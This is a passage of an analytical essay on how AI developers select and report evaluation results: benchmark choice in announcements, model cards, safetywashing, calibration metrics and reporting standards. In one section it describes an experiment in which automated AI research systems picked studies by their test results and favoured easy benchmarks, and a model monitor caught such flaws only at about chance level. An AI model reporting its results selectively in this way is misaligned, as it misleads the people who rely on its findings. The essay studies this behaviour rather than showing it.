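Anthropic has also promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. According to Ghaffary, they would have access to systems and data comparable to employees' access. This could help more than a published score, because an evaluator inside the company can see which tests the company tried and abandoned. How much they help the public will depend on what they may publish. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most useful in its autumn study. Under version 3.4, reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports may publish their criticisms as long as they keep confidential information secret. This is an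 improvement on METR's earlier review, over which Anthropic held a veto.

These demands only partly fit Porter's thesis that distrust produces strict numerical rules. Anthropic's later policies contained fewer fixed numbers than its first, even though public distrust of AI companies has grown since then. One reason may be that outsiders have had little power to contest developers' judgement, so developers could keep their discretion, as the Victorian actuaries did. Another may be that no available number is good enough, and outsiders who know this prefer a second expert's judgement to a bad rule.

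Developers might find it easier to agree on a shared vocabulary than on a shared threshold. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Developers would still have to decide how much automation is too much, but they could use the list to report where AI helps and where it doesn't, in terms that outsiders could compare.

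## Which evaluation results developers publish with a new model

A safety framework can commit a developer to running certain tests, but the developer still largely decides which results to publish when it releases a model. It usually publishes an announcement and a system card. The announcement is a blog post or press release that compares the model with its rivals on a few benchmarks. The system card, often called a model card when anyone can download the model, is a longer document in which the developer reports its evaluations, including those on safety. Most customers and journalists probably read only the announcement.

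### What announcements highlight

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They chose prominent developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four Chinese companies, and recorded every benchmark the announcements named. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in the announcement of only one model.

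Even the most widely used benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in only 46.8% of announcements. BLEU, by comparison, appeared in nearly all the translation papers that Marie and colleagues examined. Under the coordination account, we would expect more agreement among developers, but they have less reason than academics to follow a convention, because no reviewer can reject an announcement that leaves out the usual benchmark.

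A developer that can choose which results to publish has an incentive to pick those that make its model look good. Suppose two models are equally good, and the difference between their scores on any benchmark is due to chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the five where its model does best against the other, it can expect to show an average lead of about 2.4 points, and its rival can show the same lead on five other benchmarks.

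The dataset can't show how often this happens, because nobody outside the companies knows which results they left out. Developers also have innocent reasons to use different benchmarks. A coding model and an image model need different tests, and a benchmark stops being useful once every model gets nearly full marks.

The labels that developers put on benchmarks are better evidence of marketing. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The test was still about programming, so the new labels must reflect what the developers wanted to say about their models. Baack and colleagues also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used to evaluate its own model. Such a benchmark can fill a real gap, but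 the developer writes the questions knowing what its models are good at.

### Errors and changes of purpose

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions released early in 2025. That July, the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of them. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in announcements came after this review.

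This is weaker evidence against the epistemic account than it seems. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up only about 18% of the exam, so if the other questions were sound, about 5% of all answers would be wrong. That hardly matters when comparing models that score 20% and 40%, but it matters much more once the best models approach full marks. New benchmarks also tend to spread during their first year, so we can't tell from the figures whether the exam would have spread faster without the review.

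Researchers created GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in chemistry, physics and biology, to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor can't easily check. They needed questions that experts could answer but other people couldn't, even with an internet search. Developers have since made GPQA a headline measure of scientific ability. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, was the second most popular benchmark of 2025 overall and the most popular among Western developers.

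Baack and colleagues suggest that a high score on GPQA Diamond implies a model has outpaced human oversight, which encourages the idea that AI is superhuman. A simpler explanation for why developers report it is that they needed hard science questions with reliable answers, and oversight researchers had already written some. Using GPQA this way isn't necessarily a mistake, since the features that suited it to oversight experiments also make it hard to pass by looking things up. But the score doesn't measure whether people can supervise the model, which was the creators' original concern.

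None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety, which suggests that developers didn't expect safety scores to attract customers. They may still have run safety tests, because the study left out system cards, where developers normally report them.

### What developers report about social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, covered system cards as well as announcements. They read 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outside evaluators. They looked for seven subjects:

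- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- differences in performance between groups of people
- privacy
- environmental costs
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

They excluded evaluations of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, so their results don't apply to the tests in safety frameworks.

Developers reported little on subjects such as bias and environmental impact, often superficially, and their reporting on both declined over time. Outside evaluators examined bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because the researchers collected developers' reports on any subject, but searched for outside studies by subject, so those studies were bound to cover the subjects in question. They also kept only outside studies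 that had passed peer review. The decline in developers' reporting is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the comparison.

Outsiders also can't fill every gap. They can test a model's answers for stereotypes, but only the developer can say with authority where its training data came from, what its computing infrastructure cost and who moderated the content. Reuel and colleagues interviewed staff at commercial and non-profit developers and found that developers gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped get a product adopted or the law required them.

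This fits the incentive account and resembles what the fraud detection team told Madaio and colleagues about deferring to paying customers. Employees may find it easier to blame their organisation's priorities than their own, but the incentive account can be tested. If it is right, developers should start reporting their energy use soon after large customers ask for it, even if nobody has made a new argument that energy use matters.

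In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on the website Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download the weights of such models. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. The researchers also searched the cards for safety-related keywords and found terms about information security in 288, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256, and about harmful bias in 183.

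A keyword count includes warnings as well as test results. Many safety sections only state that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how it was tested or when it fails. The share of models with informative safety results must therefore be lower than 75.2%, though the survey doesn't show by how much.

The content of a model card depended mainly on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google used many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. If users' demands drove safety documentation, the most popular models should have had more of it, but this is a weak test because all 500 models were popular. The differences between companies suggest that internal habits matter, as an institutional version of the interest account would predict.

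### Separating safety from capability

The safety scores that developers do publish may rise simply because the new model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a four-step analysis to detect this.

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks. They used 12, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and analysed 26 chat models and 27 base models (which have had no training as assistants) separately.
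2. Put the benchmarks on the same scale, then find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This technique is called principal component analysis, and the sum is each model's capability score. For chat models, it captured 70.8% of all the variation in the 12 benchmarks.
3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always means safer.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the ranking by safety matches the ranking by capability.

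For *n* models, with *d* the difference between a model's two ranks and no ties, the correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank from 1 to 5 on capability, and a safety benchmark ranks them in the same order but swaps the first two and the last two. Four models then have a rank difference, *d*, of 1, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 80%. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark at 80% ranks models much like another capability test.

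| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answers difficult science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
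| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A company could have raised its ETHICS score by training a larger model, without doing any work on ethics. Training a larger model would probably also have made its sycophancy score worse. The researchers conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested mostly track capability. The results don't obviously serve the researchers' own interests, since Dan Hendrycks, the senior author, helped create both ETHICS, which did badly in the analysis, and WMDP, which did well.

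A benchmark's name was a poor predictor of its correlation. For example, AdvGLUE and the jailbreak tests both measure resistance to hostile inputs, but AdvGLUE had a correlation of 65.5%, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. The jailbreak scores are inverted attack success rates, so a higher score means fewer successful attacks.

### Can capability make a model safer?

Greater capability can make a model safer. For example, a model that knows more medicine is less likely to give dangerous medical advice by accident. TruthfulQA might therefore be a valid measure of a property that matters for safety, even though more capable models have more of it. A high correlation with capability can't by itself establish that a benchmark measures capability instead of a separate safety property, though Ren and colleagues infer that it probably does. A better test would train the same model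 in two ways and compare the results, as OpenAI did in its controlled experiments on safe completions.

They reply that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. They add that a more capable model isn't safer overall just because it makes fewer mistakes, since it may also know more about weapons. Both points hold even if capability does cause some kinds of safety. But a problem that future models will solve can still hurt people who use today's models, so it may be worth some work now. And if a new model is more truthful, its developer can fairly report the improvement, as long as it doesn't credit safety research for it.

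The researchers point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A test that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. With only 26 models, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of up to about 39% in either direction, so the figures for Discrim-Eval and human jailbreaks are compatible with no relationship.

The percentages are also out of date. The most capable model in the published list of scores was Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, and the best models now get nearly full marks on several of the 12 capability benchmarks. A new analysis would need harder benchmarks and could give different results. Ren and colleagues suspect that ANLI, a set of questions its creators wrote to fool earlier models, once measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. They recommend repeating the analysis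 whenever training methods change.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" documents one case of a developer using a benchmark misleadingly. The bias benchmark BBQ has ambiguous questions, where the model should admit that it can't know the answer, and disambiguated ones, where the text supplies the answer. Its creators included the disambiguated questions for comparison. Scores on those questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. The paper suggests several general causes of safetywashing, including public relations, seeking grants, and a habit of counting anything a safety team does as safety research. These causes are plausible, but the paper offers no internal documents or interviews to support them, and the BBQ case could be an honest mistake.

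### Two metrics for calibration

The same test questions can measure safety or capability, depending on the metric. One example is calibration, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to distrust an answer.

Researchers use at least two metrics for calibration. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. In this simple form, for a model that always states the same confidence, the Brier score can be split into two parts:

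Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part measures calibration. The second part shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%, regardless of the confidence the model states. The three models below show this effect.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
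| C | 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Model B's confidence exactly matches its accuracy, while model C gives every answer 100% confidence and is wrong one time in ten. B is better on calibration error, but C is much better on the Brier score because it gets more answers right. Ren and colleagues tested chat models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and found that the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error. The Brier score is still reasonable for comparing two calibration methods on one model if the model's accuracy stays the same. But a developer that used it to compare a new model with an older one would mostly be reporting that the new model was more accurate.

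### An experiment on selective reporting

People can nearly always defend their choice of metric, so it is difficult to show that they chose it because it made their results look good. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested for this in two software systems instead. The systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, use language models to plan experiments, run them and write papers.

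The researchers invented a task so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. Each system had to develop a method for learning a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. The prompt gave two equally justified metrics. Both measured accuracy, but one gave more weight to sequences with more different shapes, and the other to sequences with more different colours. The researchers then made one metric look worse by mislabelling 30% of either the most shape-varied or the most colour-varied sequences in the test data. In a trial with a simple method, mislabelling the colour-varied sequences produced scores of 61.6% on the colour metric and 66.6% on the shape metric.

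A system that reported selectively would leave out whichever metric looked worse. The researchers also varied which metric the prompt listed first and ran each system ten times in every condition.

| Metric made to look worse | Metric listed first | Agent Laboratory reported | The AI Scientist v2 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | Shape only, 100% | Both, 50%; shape only, 20% |
| Colour | Shape | Shape only, 100% | Both, 40% |
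| Shape | Colour | Both, 100% | Both, 60% |
| Colour | Colour | Both, 70%; shape only, 30% | Both, 70% |

In its remaining runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric, only others such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system chose metrics to make its results look better. Agent Laboratory reported only the flattering metric in 13 of its 40 runs and only the unflattering one in 10. Its choice depended mostly on the order in which the prompt listed the metrics, which is arbitrary but doesn't favour better-looking results. In three runs it left out the unflattering colour metric even though the prompt listed it first, but three runs are too few to establish a preference.

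This is a weaker test of selective reporting than it appears, at least for Agent Laboratory. The system's records show that when the prompt listed the shape metric first, the system chose that metric while planning, before it had any results to show which metric would be more favorable. It could have switched metrics later but didn't.

Both systems followed good practice less often when they already had results to choose from. In another experiment, the researchers gave each system five completed studies and let its internal scoring process select the best one. They then swapped the test results so that the study with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that study before the swap but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Selecting a study by its test result inflates the reported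 score in the same way as testing five outcomes in one drug trial and reporting only the best.

The AI Scientist v2 also tended to choose easy benchmarks when it knew the best existing score on each. It made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it knew these scores, compared with 18.0% when it didn't. These results suggest that a system can select favourable evidence without career or financial incentives, as long as it can see the scores and something in its design or training favours high ones. The study covers only two systems, and newer models may behave differently.

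The researchers also asked a language model to detect such flaws in a sample where half of the projects had them. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as chance. Given the records of the work and the code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, so natural ones may be harder to find. Like the finished paper, a system card doesn't show readers which tests the developer ran but left out.

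### Standards for reporting

Several groups want developers to report evaluations in a standard form. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for downloadable models that would state which earlier models a new one derives from, who or what shaped its behaviour in training, and how its safety was tested. Ren and colleagues want the creators of every new safety benchmark to publish its correlation with capability, so that readers can at least see whether scores tend to rise simply because models become more capable.

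*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working website that combines existing databases into a public record of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each result, the site shows whether anyone could repeat the test, how well the benchmark's creators documented it, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. The researchers also interviewed 12 people in technical and policy jobs, and all of the policy participants brought up the question of who had reported a result.

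Published scores usually come with little information about how the test was run. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the record, the source left out at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of an answer. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported, outside evaluators gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers gave none.

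For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of them. GPT-5's published scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of these differences may be errors in the database, because the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right only 77.4% of the time when checked. But a real difference of 14 points could easily exceed the lead a developer advertises over its rivals.

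The site's completeness score shows that a reporting standard can itself mislead. The score is the share of 28 documentation fields that contain information, and the median benchmark scored 10.7%, or 3 fields. The site gets most of this information from cards that another program generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest 11%. A low score may therefore mean that the program hasn't processed the benchmark yet, rather than that its creators documented it poorly.

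Reuel and colleagues warn that high scores can mislead too, because developers could use them for safetywashing by treating complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation. A benchmark like ETHICS could have all 28 fields filled in and still mostly measure capability. The researchers avoided letter grades and pass marks for this reason, but admit they can't fully prevent the misreading. They also worry that a widely used standard could crowd out alternatives and preserve its creators' assumptions about what a complete evaluation is. The same process kept BLEU in use, and it would be harder to reverse if regulators adopted the standard.

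Voluntary forms also do little to change the incentives that staff described in the interviews on social impacts. In that earlier study, Reuel and colleagues called for laws requiring developers to disclose what only they know, and for more support for independent evaluators. A legal duty to disclose would change what developers gain by staying silent about energy use or moderators' working conditions. It would help less with selective reporting of benchmark scores unless it also covered unpublished tests.

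The Evaluation Cards site has a field for linking to a plan that evaluators registered before seeing any results, much as drug companies register their trials. In June 2026, that field was empty for every benchmark.
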